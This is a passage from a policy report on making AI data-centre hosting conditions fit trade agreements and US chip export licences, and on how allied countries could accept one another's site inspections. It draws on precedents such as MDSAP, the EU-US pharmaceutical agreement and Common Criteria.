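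The rewards for compliance also need to be checked against trade agreements. If Japan allowed its hospitals to use only AI services that run in coalition countries, it would in effect force providers running their services in Texas to move them. Governments have more freedom with public contracts, because the digital chapters of CPTPP and USMCA exclude government purchasing, but separate agreements on public procurement may still require equal treatment.

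A market-access rule, such as a fee for companies that refuse to report training runs done elsewhere, would be harder to defend than a hosting condition. Although the fee would not force any computing to move, foreign developers could argue that it was a barrier aimed at them if they alone trained models large enough to report. Members would have to show that they needed the reports for safety and could not get them through a less restrictive rule.

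### Registration, reports and model weights

#### Registering sites

Registration mainly raises the question of equal treatment. CPTPP's Article 9.14 lets a government request information from foreign investors for statistical purposes or as part of applying its laws fairly. The government must protect confidential information whose disclosure would harm a company's competitive position.

The register should therefore use the same capacity threshold for every owner and keep chip counts confidential. A threshold based on a company's worldwide revenue would be riskier, because it might cover Microsoft's 120 MW site in France but not an identical French-owned site next door.

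#### Reporting training runs

A training report need not include source code. Counting operations performed abroad does not force the developer to move them, so it does not breach the ban on rules that require local computing.

The information could reach a competitor. Article 9.10 bars governments from making investors transfer "proprietary knowledge" to a person in the host country. If South Korea gave an American developer's training report to a Korean company that was building its own model, the developer could argue that the reporting rule was a forced transfer of technology. The text should limit access to named officials, ban commercial use and require only the facts the authority needs.

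#### Protecting model weights

A security standard for weights could restrict trade. A rule against copying weights from Canada to Texas would restrict the movement of data, which CPTPP and USMCA generally protect. A requirement to use a Canadian encryption product would favour local technology, which Article 9.10 of CPTPP bans. The standard should specify how well a company must protect its weights, but let the company choose the product and move the files across borders.

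Certificates can cause a similar problem. The EU-South Korea *Agreement on Digital Trade* (Council of the European Union, 2025) treats a requirement to use facilities certified by the host as one possible form of forced local computing. It allows such restrictions for legitimate objectives, including cybersecurity and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence", if they go no further than necessary. Members could reduce the risk by accepting equivalent certificates from other countries. Under USMCA, governments should also try to use consensus-based standards for cybersecurity, which favours a shared international standard over a separate Canadian one.

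#### Reporting incidents

Requiring incident reports carries the least legal risk. Both CPTPP and USMCA encourage governments to cooperate on cyber incidents, though neither requires companies to report them. The 72-hour deadline also matches New York's law for large developers, so an American company would find it hard to argue that only foreign governments impose such a burden.

The content of the report could still cause a dispute. An authority needs to know what happened, which systems it affected and what the company has done. It should not demand the complete source code of the failed program in a 72-hour report. If officials later need the code, they can open an investigation.

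### Inspections and source code

An annual inspection need not involve source code. Inspectors might want the code only if the chips and the company's records did not agree.

Suppose the chips at a 100 MW site in Canada could have performed about 2.6 × 10^26 operations over 60 days. The developer has reported no training run above 10^26 operations, and its records list most of the chips' time as inference. If the developer's own software produced those records, the inspectors may want to check how the software classifies each task, which could mean reading its source code.

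CPTPP would probably allow this. Its ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A program that one developer wrote to manage its own chips is not a mass-market product. Britain has also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which would strengthen its case.

USMCA is stricter. Its Article 19.16 covers all software that a person from another member country owns, including the algorithms in its source code. Canada may not require access to the source code or algorithms as a condition for using the software in its territory. If refusing to show the code could lead to disconnection, the developer could argue that Canada had imposed such a condition.

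However, the same article lets a regulator demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. An order to examine one program because a site's records do not match its chips fits this wording well. A standing rule that every developer hand over all its training code each year fits it badly, even if officials call it an inspection. The ordinary annual visit falls between the two, so the conditions should not rely on it as a reason to demand code.

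It also matters who inspects, because USMCA's exception refers to a regulatory body of a member country. If a Canadian regulator let a Japanese inspector read an American developer's code, the developer could object that Japan is not a member. The Japanese inspector could still count chips, and Canada could have its own officials read the source code and share only their conclusions with Japan.

The EU-South Korea agreement has the best wording for a coalition to copy. It lets regulators demand code for an inspection, before or after a company puts the software into use, to enforce rules with a legitimate public purpose. The inspection does not have to be "specific". The agreement also covers outside bodies that use powers delegated by the government, so a licensed inspection company could carry out the inspection.

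The European consumer organisation BEUC is less confident. Its *Key points on EU Korea Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) warns that the source-code clause may limit regulators' ability to check whether companies obey digital laws. The exception addresses much of this concern, but a company could still dispute whether a particular demand served a legitimate purpose. Members would be safer if their own laws named AI safety as a purpose of inspections.

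None of these source-code clauses mentions model weights. Weights are numbers, not written instructions, so on an ordinary reading the clauses do not cover them. However, the possible USMCA side letter suggests the question is not settled. Inspectors can mostly avoid the question, because they can check who has access to a file without copying or reading it.

A short addition to the fifth example condition would deal with most of these risks:

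Inspectors may not demand source code or copies of model weights during the annual visit. If the records conflict, the authority may open a written investigation into the conflict and examine the relevant code at the company's premises, but it must keep the code secret.

This wording would slow down an honest inspector, who would need an extra order before reading the code. A dishonest company might use the delay to change its records. The authority could require the company to preserve its code and records from the moment an inspector reports a conflict, which USMCA's exception also allows.

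### Claims by investors

A company may object most strongly to conditions that a government adds after the company has built its site. Suppose an owner opens a 150 MW data centre in Canada in 2027, and Canada introduces the example conditions in 2029. Under CPTPP, an investor with the right to claim must first seek consultations. It can go to arbitration after six months if it has given at least 90 days' notice. It must file within three and a half years of learning about the alleged breach and the loss.

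The owner would probably lose if it complained only that the rules had changed. Under Article 9.6, a government does not break its promise of fair treatment merely by disappointing an investor's expectations. An annex adds that non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare, including safety, are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". Arbitrators deciding an indirect expropriation claim would consider the economic effect, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

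By the Carnegie study's figures, spending $60 million on compliance over twelve years would equal only about 0.4% of the value of a 150 MW site. Permanent disconnection could destroy most of that value, so the penalty creates far more legal risk than the rule itself. Members should give the owner a warning, a hearing and time to correct the breach before cutting the power.

Ministers should also avoid promising developers that the rules will never change, because a written promise would strengthen an owner's claim that new rules interfered with its reasonable expectations. Approval letters could state that the government may later add safety and reporting rules for all large sites. The transition period, which gives owners until they next replace their chips to do expensive building work, would also help.

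Few American owners could bring such a claim directly. USMCA no longer allows American investors to claim against Canada, and the United States has no treaty that would let them claim against Britain, France, Germany or Japan. The US-South Korea agreement does allow such claims. An American company could also try to claim against Canada under CPTPP by owning its Canadian site through a subsidiary in Japan. Canada could refuse if the subsidiary had no substantial business in another member country, but many large cloud companies have real businesses in those countries.

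### Pressure from Washington

A host could face American tariffs even if its conditions break no trade agreement. Under section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative (USTR) can act against a foreign practice that it considers unreasonable and a burden on American commerce, and USTR makes the decision itself.

The US government is using this power now. In November 2026 USTR (2026) found against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed tariffs of up to 15% on South Korean goods and warned that the rate could rise to 25% if consultations failed or South Korea did not meet its commitments, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*. A rise from 15% to 25% would add $1 billion a year in tariffs for every $10 billion of annual exports. According to Reuters' *US poised to unveil new tariffs targeting S. Korea* (2026),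 the investigation also covered the EU and Japan, and the new duties would partly replace import taxes that the US Supreme Court struck down in February.

These findings concern factories, not digital rules. However, several prospective members have also made promises to Washington about digital rules:

- South Korea promised in a joint fact sheet of November 2025 that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.
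- The EU agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and confirmed that it would not make content companies pay fees for using telecom networks.
- Britain agreed in May 2025 to negotiate digital trade rules but kept its digital services tax.
- Japan concentrated on investment and goods in its 2025 tariff deal, so its clearest digital promises remain those of 2019.

South Korea's deal cut its tariff from 25% to 15% in return for $350 billion of investment. Its trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, wants to settle later disputes within that deal instead of facing new tariffs, according to *S. Korean trade minister meets USTR to resolve pending issues* (IANS, 2026). *美 301조 후속조치 앞두고…여한구, 워싱턴서 '통상 외교전'* (박, 2026) reports that Yeo told Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division in July 2026 that South Korea's digital laws did not target any country or company.

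Washington has also threatened countries over their digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral among the firms that benefit from access to the American market. Canada had already cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, but gained little lasting protection. By November 2026 the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). If that trade continued unchanged, the tariff would cost about $10 billion a year.

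Fines under a neutral rule can still look discriminatory. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), a report for an American think tank, calculates that South Korea's average competition fine for American companies was 21 times the average for Korean ones between 2016 and 2025. Without fines for abuse of a dominant position, the ratio falls to three. These averages are weak evidence of bias, because they compare companies of different sizes and different offences. But under the example conditions, American companies would file almost all the reports and might pay almost all the fines, so members would need to publish the reasons for each penalty and enforce the rules just as strictly at Mistral's sites.

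The hosts' best answer to Washington is that American state laws already contain the same reporting threshold and deadline. Those laws have no equivalent to foreign inspections, so the inspections would attract the most pressure.

### Defending a shared rule

Common conditions would be easier to defend in a legal dispute than a rule set by one country alone. If six hosts with different industries adopt the same text, an opponent will find it harder to argue that the rule is disguised protection for one country's firms. Shared technical evidence would also help each host show that the rule was necessary. A tribunal would still judge each government's actions separately, and the hosts would still be bound by promises they have made to the United States.

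Members could declare in advance that they consider the conditions compatible with the agreements between them, and promise not to bring cases against one another over the conditions. An official interpretation of CPTPP that bound investor tribunals would require the consent of all CPTPP members, including Malaysia, a rival host with little reason to help. Amending CPTPP is another option. A Pacific Economic Cooperation Council report on the agreement's digital chapter proposes widening it to cover cloud computing and AI governance, as one of 13 recommendations (PECC 2025).

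Political pressure is different, because if six hosts share a rule, Washington has to confront all of them or leave the rule in place somewhere, and tariffs on six countries raise more prices for American buyers. But USTR has just acted against 14 economies at once, and the G7 countries gave way together over the minimum tax. Washington could also threaten only South Korea, or offer it a separate exemption. The hosts could make this harder by agreeing that no member would negotiate an exemption alone, and that any concession to American companies would apply in every member country.

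## Fitting the conditions to US export licences

Besides threatening tariffs, the United States can put pressure on host countries through its export law, which still applies to advanced AI chips after they leave the US. A host's conditions and the US rules will therefore often cover the same building, chips and tenants. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues both the rules and the licences.

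### How US law reaches a data centre abroad

US export law covers shipments from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can apply to an Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway. If one French cloud company sells such chips to another, the sale may need a US licence.

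US export licences can carry conditions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China, and began to judge each one separately. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches conditions to these sales, including a limit on volume, independent testing of the chips, and customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

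Until November 2026, these rules let a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips rent them in another country, because BIS did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. BIS had reached that conclusion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

### Favoured allies, approved operators and Gulf deals

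In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped exports to most countries. It also placed a new control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

Under the rule, 18 allies and partners could receive chips without individual licences, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Germany and the main Nordic hosts. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list, so the rule would have treated sites in the single market differently depending on which member state they were in.

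Companies could also qualify for approval. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had created an authorisation that let trusted data centre operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split this authorisation in two. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could obtain a "universal" authorisation to build in most of the world, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, could apply for a "national" one. Approved companies had to accept additional obligations.

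Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

In May 2026 BIS had to clarify that an older licence requirement was still in force. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023 and covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

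Meanwhile, Washington negotiated separate deals with Gulf governments. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a US think tank report, describes plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The governments announced these plans before settling the security measures.

The terms became clearer in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, each full purchase would fill a site of about 70 MW, which would be too small for the example conditions to apply.

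### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and closed much of the gap in controls on rented chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026 without prior public consultation. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

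A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to customers from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These customers are companies that have their headquarters there, or whose ultimate parent does. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), there are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS judges each application separately. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

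The duty to obtain a licence can also arise after the chips have been installed. If a data centre in Sweden opens with only European customers and later rents a large cluster to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, whatever their nationality. Sites that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable.

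#### The threshold in chips and megawatts

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

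990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts a chip, so 760 of them need about 1 MW. Newer chips reach the threshold with less power:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | About 15,800 | About 40,000 |
| Chips at the US threshold | About 760 | 300 |
| Power at the US threshold | About 1 MW | About 0.6 MW |
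| TPP of a 100 MW site | About 1.2 billion | 2 billion |
| 100 MW site compared with the threshold | About 100 times | About 170 times |

The threshold in the example conditions is based on the size of the site, while the threshold in the US rule is based on how much of the site certain customers use. A 5 MW site in Finland that rents 400 GB200 chips to a Chinese company would need a US licence but would be exempt from the example conditions. A 300 MW site with only European and American customers would have to meet all five conditions but would need no licence under the remote-access rule.

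A customer at the US threshold would also be far too small to trigger a training report. If 300 GB200 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A host that wanted its register to help with US licensing would therefore have to include much smaller sites. Britain's cyber security bill would come close, because it covers data centres from 1 MW.

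#### Linked sites

The US threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Sites are linked if their operator networks them to work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Suppose a cloud company has three linked sites in Norway and rents 300 H100s at each to the same Chinese customer. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million, so the company needs a licence.

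The draft conditions would count buildings as one site if a single company controls them and their chips can work on the same training run. This test and the US one would often give the same answer, but they could differ if, for example, two sites share customer traffic and keep copies of the same data but have too slow a connection to train a model together. The members could avoid confusion by having operators list their network connections once and letting each government apply its own test to the list.

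#### Five more countries and the American exclusion

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

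The new licence requirement makes South-East Asia less convenient for some projects displaced by hosting conditions, but not for those of the large American cloud companies. If Microsoft moved a planned site from Canada to Malaysia, it could still use the exclusion, whereas a Japanese or French cloud company building there would need a licence. The rule therefore does little to reduce leakage by the companies that own most of the chips, and it puts competitors from allied countries at a disadvantage.

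Shipments to Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Germany and the Nordic hosts do not need a licence based on destination alone. But BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, or a lower status in the US export control system. An allied host therefore has its own reasons to know who rents the chips on its territory.

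### Where the two sets of rules meet

#### One audit for both governments

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The draft register already has entries for each site's tenants and its number of chips of each type. If it also recorded where each tenant's ultimate parent is based and how many chips the tenant rents, an official could work out whether the site was above the US threshold.

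An annual inspection could then serve both governments. At a 150 MW site in Canada, inspectors could check a sample of rental contracts as well as the chips. Canada would learn whether the register was accurate, and Washington would get evidence that nobody had moved chips elsewhere or rented large numbers to a company that needed a licence. BIS would have to agree to accept this evidence, since it has no general duty to rely on a foreign inspection.

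Sharing the findings could also cause trouble. If Canadian inspectors found an unlicensed Chinese tenant, Canada would have to decide whether to tell Washington. Operators might be less honest when registering if they expected the information to lead straight to American penalties. The members should decide what they will pass on and tell companies before they register.

#### Duties that add up

Some duties under US licences and the host's conditions overlap very little. The host does not learn about a training run or a dangerous incident through a US licence, and a company that meets the host's conditions still needs a US licence. A company covered by both must pay the compliance costs of each.

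The licensing burden may depend on timing. Suppose a developer is about to install 50,000 GB200 chips at a 100 MW site in Britain, and a Chinese company wants to rent slightly more than 300 of them. Read literally, the US rule may require the supplier to get a licence for the whole shipment, because all the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to that company.

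The tenant would bring in about $1.2 million of the site's nearly $200 million in monthly revenue. If the licence delayed the site by three months, the loss would be an estimated $178 million, based on Carnegie's American figures. That is more than the tenant would pay in 12 years at the same rent. Most operators would turn the tenant away or install its chips at a separate, unlinked site. Britain's conditions could add paperwork at the British site, but the US licence would cause the delay.

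Hosts can avoid adding to that delay by running their own checks while BIS considers the application, just as they can while a developer waits for a grid connection.

#### Demands that US rules restrict

A host might also require something that a company cannot legally provide without US permission. In its Expectations, Australia asks data centres to offer start-ups and researchers favourable terms. If Australia turned this into a duty to serve every local company equally, the Sydney subsidiary of a Chinese company could ask for 1,000 GB200 chips. Those chips would total 40 million TPP, more than three times the US threshold. The operator would have to refuse the customer, obtain a licence or break US law.

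Inspections could create a similar conflict. When Washington made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026, a Canadian inspector would have needed an exception to run either model while investigating an incident. The example conditions mostly avoid this problem, because inspectors see chips and records and do not need to run the models.

In such a conflict, BIS decides whether the company may provide the access or information, and the host decides whether the site may keep running without it. The host's courts cannot order BIS to grant a licence, nor can BIS order, for example, a Canadian grid company to keep a data centre connected.

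In practice the American decision would probably prevail, because a company that defies BIS may lose its supply of advanced chips everywhere, while one that defies Canada may lose one site. The EU has a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and hosts could in theory pass something similar for chips. But companies would then have to choose which government to disobey, and most would fear losing their chips more than paying a fine.

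The members could instead add a procedure to the conditions:

If another country's law restricts what a company may show or provide, the company must tell the authority within ten days, name the law, apply for any available permission and offer another way to establish the same fact.

The authority could then pause that demand while enforcing the rest of the conditions. If BIS would not let a foreign inspector see a technical file, for example, the company could offer a signed summary from an auditor both governments trusted. The authority should still be able to penalise a company that used US law as an excuse but had not applied for permission.

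### Seeking American recognition or staying separate

Hosts could ask Washington to treat their conditions as grounds for easier licensing. Negotiated tiers could put the Carnegie study's idea of favourable chip access into practice by tying each country's access to its commitments. The Diffusion Rule also had tiers, but Washington chose the favoured countries itself.

Recognition would give members a benefit that rival hosts could not match by speeding up their own permits. It could also help the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that without a coalition, the country will face constant pressure to share sensitive technology through one-off deals with individual governments. From 2023 to 2025, Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the export controls.

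Egan's report also recommends treating Britain and Australia as trusted partners for frontier AI, and working through international standards bodies to strengthen data centre security. Egan wants frontier training to remain in the United States and its closest allies, which would give those allies some bargaining power over the security terms.

For now, however, the United States has little to offer in return. Most prospective members can already import chips without a destination-based licence, so easier licensing would help them only in special cases. It would become much more valuable if the United States brought back worldwide controls, but the hosts would then be negotiating to regain access they have today.

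The US government's aims also differ from the hosts'. It uses licences mainly to keep computing power away from China and other rivals, while the example conditions are meant to reveal dangerous incidents and large training runs, regardless of who is responsible. American officials might value the register and the security standard but care little about the incident reports. If recognition depended on their approval, hosts would be tempted to strengthen the conditions those officials liked and neglect the rest.

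The strongest argument for keeping host rules separate is the short life of American policies. Washington announced the end of the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. If Canada had defined protected weights by reference to the new US control, it would have had to change its definition when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that control. The latest rule gave companies little warning and came from an unusual source: the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Hosts therefore cannot assume that an understanding with BIS officials would bind the rest of the US government.

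Separate rules would survive such changes, but companies would have to duplicate more work. The members can limit the duplication by collecting information in a form that American officials could also use, while still putting every duty in their own law. For example, Canada could list chips by type, calculate their TPP and record each tenant's ultimate parent. Operators would save time if BIS recognised the Canadian inspection, which would continue under Canadian law even if BIS later withdrew recognition.

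Three requests to Washington would fit this approach. BIS could accept a member's inspection as evidence that an operator had checked its customers. It could extend the American exclusion in the five additional countries to companies from member countries that meet the conditions at all their large sites. That extension would remove a disadvantage for Japanese and French cloud companies and give their governments a reason to join. BIS could also promise to consult members before adding any of them to the list of countries to which exports need a licence.

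The hosts have until 19 January 2027, when BIS stops accepting comments, to make these requests if they want to influence the current rule. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as key subjects for comment. The hosts could submit a joint comment on shared definitions without first signing an agreement with one another.

Congress may also change the rules. In early December 2026 it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. If Congress puts detailed licence duties into law, BIS may no longer be able to waive them for allied hosts. The hosts would then need to seek recognition from Congress too. They should not promise companies easier licensing until the bill's final text is known.

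## Accepting one another's inspections

The fifth example condition requires each large data centre to admit one inspection a year. Japan might want assurance about a site in Canada, perhaps because it buys computing only from companies that follow the rules at all their sites in member countries. It could ask to send its own inspectors, or it could accept the Canadian report. Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept one another's inspections or certificates in place of their own. Each government still decides what to do about the findings. For example, Japan could accept Canada's count of the chips and still consider the site's security too weak for its hospitals' data.

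### Six steps towards recognition

Governments can build this trust in six steps:

1. Agree on a common standard, so that all inspectors check the same things.
2. Qualify the inspectors by checking their training, independence and ability to keep secrets.
3. Make joint visits, in which one country's inspectors watch another's at work.
4. Compare the results, to see whether different countries draw the same conclusions about the same site.
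5. Accept reports in place of separate visits.
6. Suspend acceptance if an inspectorate's work gets worse.

From the beginning, the agreement should let each government suspend its acceptance of another country's inspection reports, because governments would be slow to start accepting them without that right.

### One audit for five medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a medical device maker satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit. Private auditing bodies carry out the audits, and the five regulators jointly assess those bodies. A public manual lists the auditors' tasks and links each one to an international quality standard or a national rule.

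The regulators began planning in 2012 and ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. To qualify, an auditing body had to pass an assessment at its head office and then carry out three audits while regulators watched. Only three of the 13 bodies had done both by the end of the pilot, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017).

The pilot also tested whether one report could serve several governments. Four regulators read the same 61 reports, of which only 36 (59%) could have supported decisions by all four. The target was over 80%, and three of the regulators could each have used that share of the reports. The regulators had planned to measure how often they drew the same conclusions from a report, but dropped this test because each applied different criteria. Hosts with identical definitions and forms would find such a comparison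 easier.

By the end of 2016, only 161 manufacturing sites had volunteered for the programme, about half the target. Canada then made it compulsory for companies seeking its medical device licences, and remained the only member to do so, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2025). *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) counts 7,357 participating sites and 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025. In a 2024 Japanese survey, 85% of respondents said the programme had reduced their on-site audits, though only 67.5% saw a cost benefit.

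Some regulators accept the reports only with limits. At the same workshop as Ishibashi, a South Korean official said that in 2025 the country had used MDSAP reports to waive 40 initial on-site inspections. South Korea still sends inspectors if a report lists one fault of the most serious grade or two of the second most serious. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the agency may accept the reports in place of its routine inspections, but it still checks radiation controls itself.

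### Medicine factories in Europe and the United States

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the FDA acknowledges in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) that the agreement was never fully implemented. They later tried again more methodically. From 2014, FDA experts watched EU officials audit the inspectorates of all 28 member states, according to Abdoo (2019) in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. The FDA also checked each regulator's conflict-of-interest rules and obtained confidentiality commitments from each one.

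The FDA then recognised the inspectorates in groups as they qualified. France, Italy and Spain were among the first in November 2017, Germany followed in June 2019, and Slovakia was last in July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The checks had taken about five years. A coalition of hosts could also recognise members one at a time, so that Canada and Britain would not have to wait for the slowest inspectorate.

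By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. In fiscal 2025 it recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign agencies, 368 of them in the EU, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It probably saved fewer than 392 visits, because it would not have inspected all of those factories itself that year. It also carried out 227 inspections of its own in the EU, although these include medical device makers, which the agreement does not cover.

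The agreement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The FDA finished assessing the EU's inspectorates for veterinary medicines only in May 2026. In exceptional cases, either side may inspect in the other's territory at any time.

Regulators' old habits can limit the savings from accepting one another's inspections. *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), by the European pharmaceutical industry association EFPIA, reports that some agencies' internal guidance requires them to visit a factory themselves at least every five years. Others hesitate to use a report whose scope is worded slightly differently from their own. Japan inspected one American factory in the survey nine times and Australia inspected it once, though Japan does some of its inspections on paper. Companies reported 25% fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2015–2019, which the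 association takes as a sign that regulators are relying on one another more.

### Certificates for secure IT products

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as network equipment, printers and smart-card chips. A laboratory tests the product, a national body certifies it, and the other member countries accept the certificate. France, the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea issue certificates. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7, and each level requires a more thorough examination than the one below it.

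Members have narrowed the range of certificates they recognise. In 2012 their management committee proposed to stop recognising most certificates above EAL2, although two countries objected, according to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's information security agency (BSI), explains that an arrangement ratified in September 2014 replaced the one from May 2000. Members now recognise levels above EAL2, up to EAL4, only if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements that members, companies and laboratories wrote together for one type of product. Without such a profile, other members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

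This limit affects many products. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, counts 382 products certified that year, 186 of them at EAL4 or above. If each product would otherwise have needed one more evaluation abroad, the arrangement saved 382 evaluations, but many companies might never have sought a second one.

The committee expected shared profiles to make results repeatable and comparable. Hosts should therefore expect to trust one another's findings most where they have agreed exactly what to test. They should also heed the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*, which warns buyers not to judge a product's risk by its certificate alone.

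### What hosts could recognise first

The coalition would begin with a public inspection manual and a test for inspectors. It could not simply hire certified ones. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that the international networks that accredit certifiers would first have to extend their work to AI. After joint visits, members could start to recognise some findings well before others:

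| Finding | What the inspector checks | When others could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | A sample of racks against the register | After joint visits produce matching counts |
| Physical security | Doors, cameras and lists of people with access | After joint visits |
| Site records | Rental contracts, electricity use and incident logs | After members agree on common forms |
| Protection of weights | Who can open the files, and whether an attacker could reach them | Basic checks early, the rest after members write a shared profile |
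| Evidence about training | Whether the records account for the chips' time | Last |

Chip counts require the least judgement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments gave them access to the sites. Belfield suggests protecting trade secrets by examining only randomly chosen chips or racks.

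A modest sample can be enough. At 72 chips a rack, a common Nvidia design, a site with 50,000 chips has about 700 racks. If 5% of them do not match the register, the chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one of these is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

Inspectors who check only a sample of the listed racks would miss an unlisted room full of chips, so they also have to walk through the building and compare its electricity use with the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras, like those in nuclear plants, which could show whether anyone had moved chips between visits.

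Protection of model weights is harder to compare between countries. Two inspectors can agree that a developer lists everyone who may open the weights but disagree about whether a skilled attacker could steal them. The developer's staff may also work in another country, where the host's inspectors cannot watch them. Members could accept one another's inspections of the access list early and let each country's security agency judge the risk of theft until they have a shared profile.

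Members should accept one another's evidence about training last. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and an outsider checks the records. The outsider might repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a large training run. They consider this difficult, but they assume a powerful state is trying to cheat, and inspecting a company in an allied country should be easier. Until the methods improve, members should accept a report as evidence that the inspectors saw consistent records, but not as proof that the site hosted no secret training run.

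### Testing a model and inspecting a building

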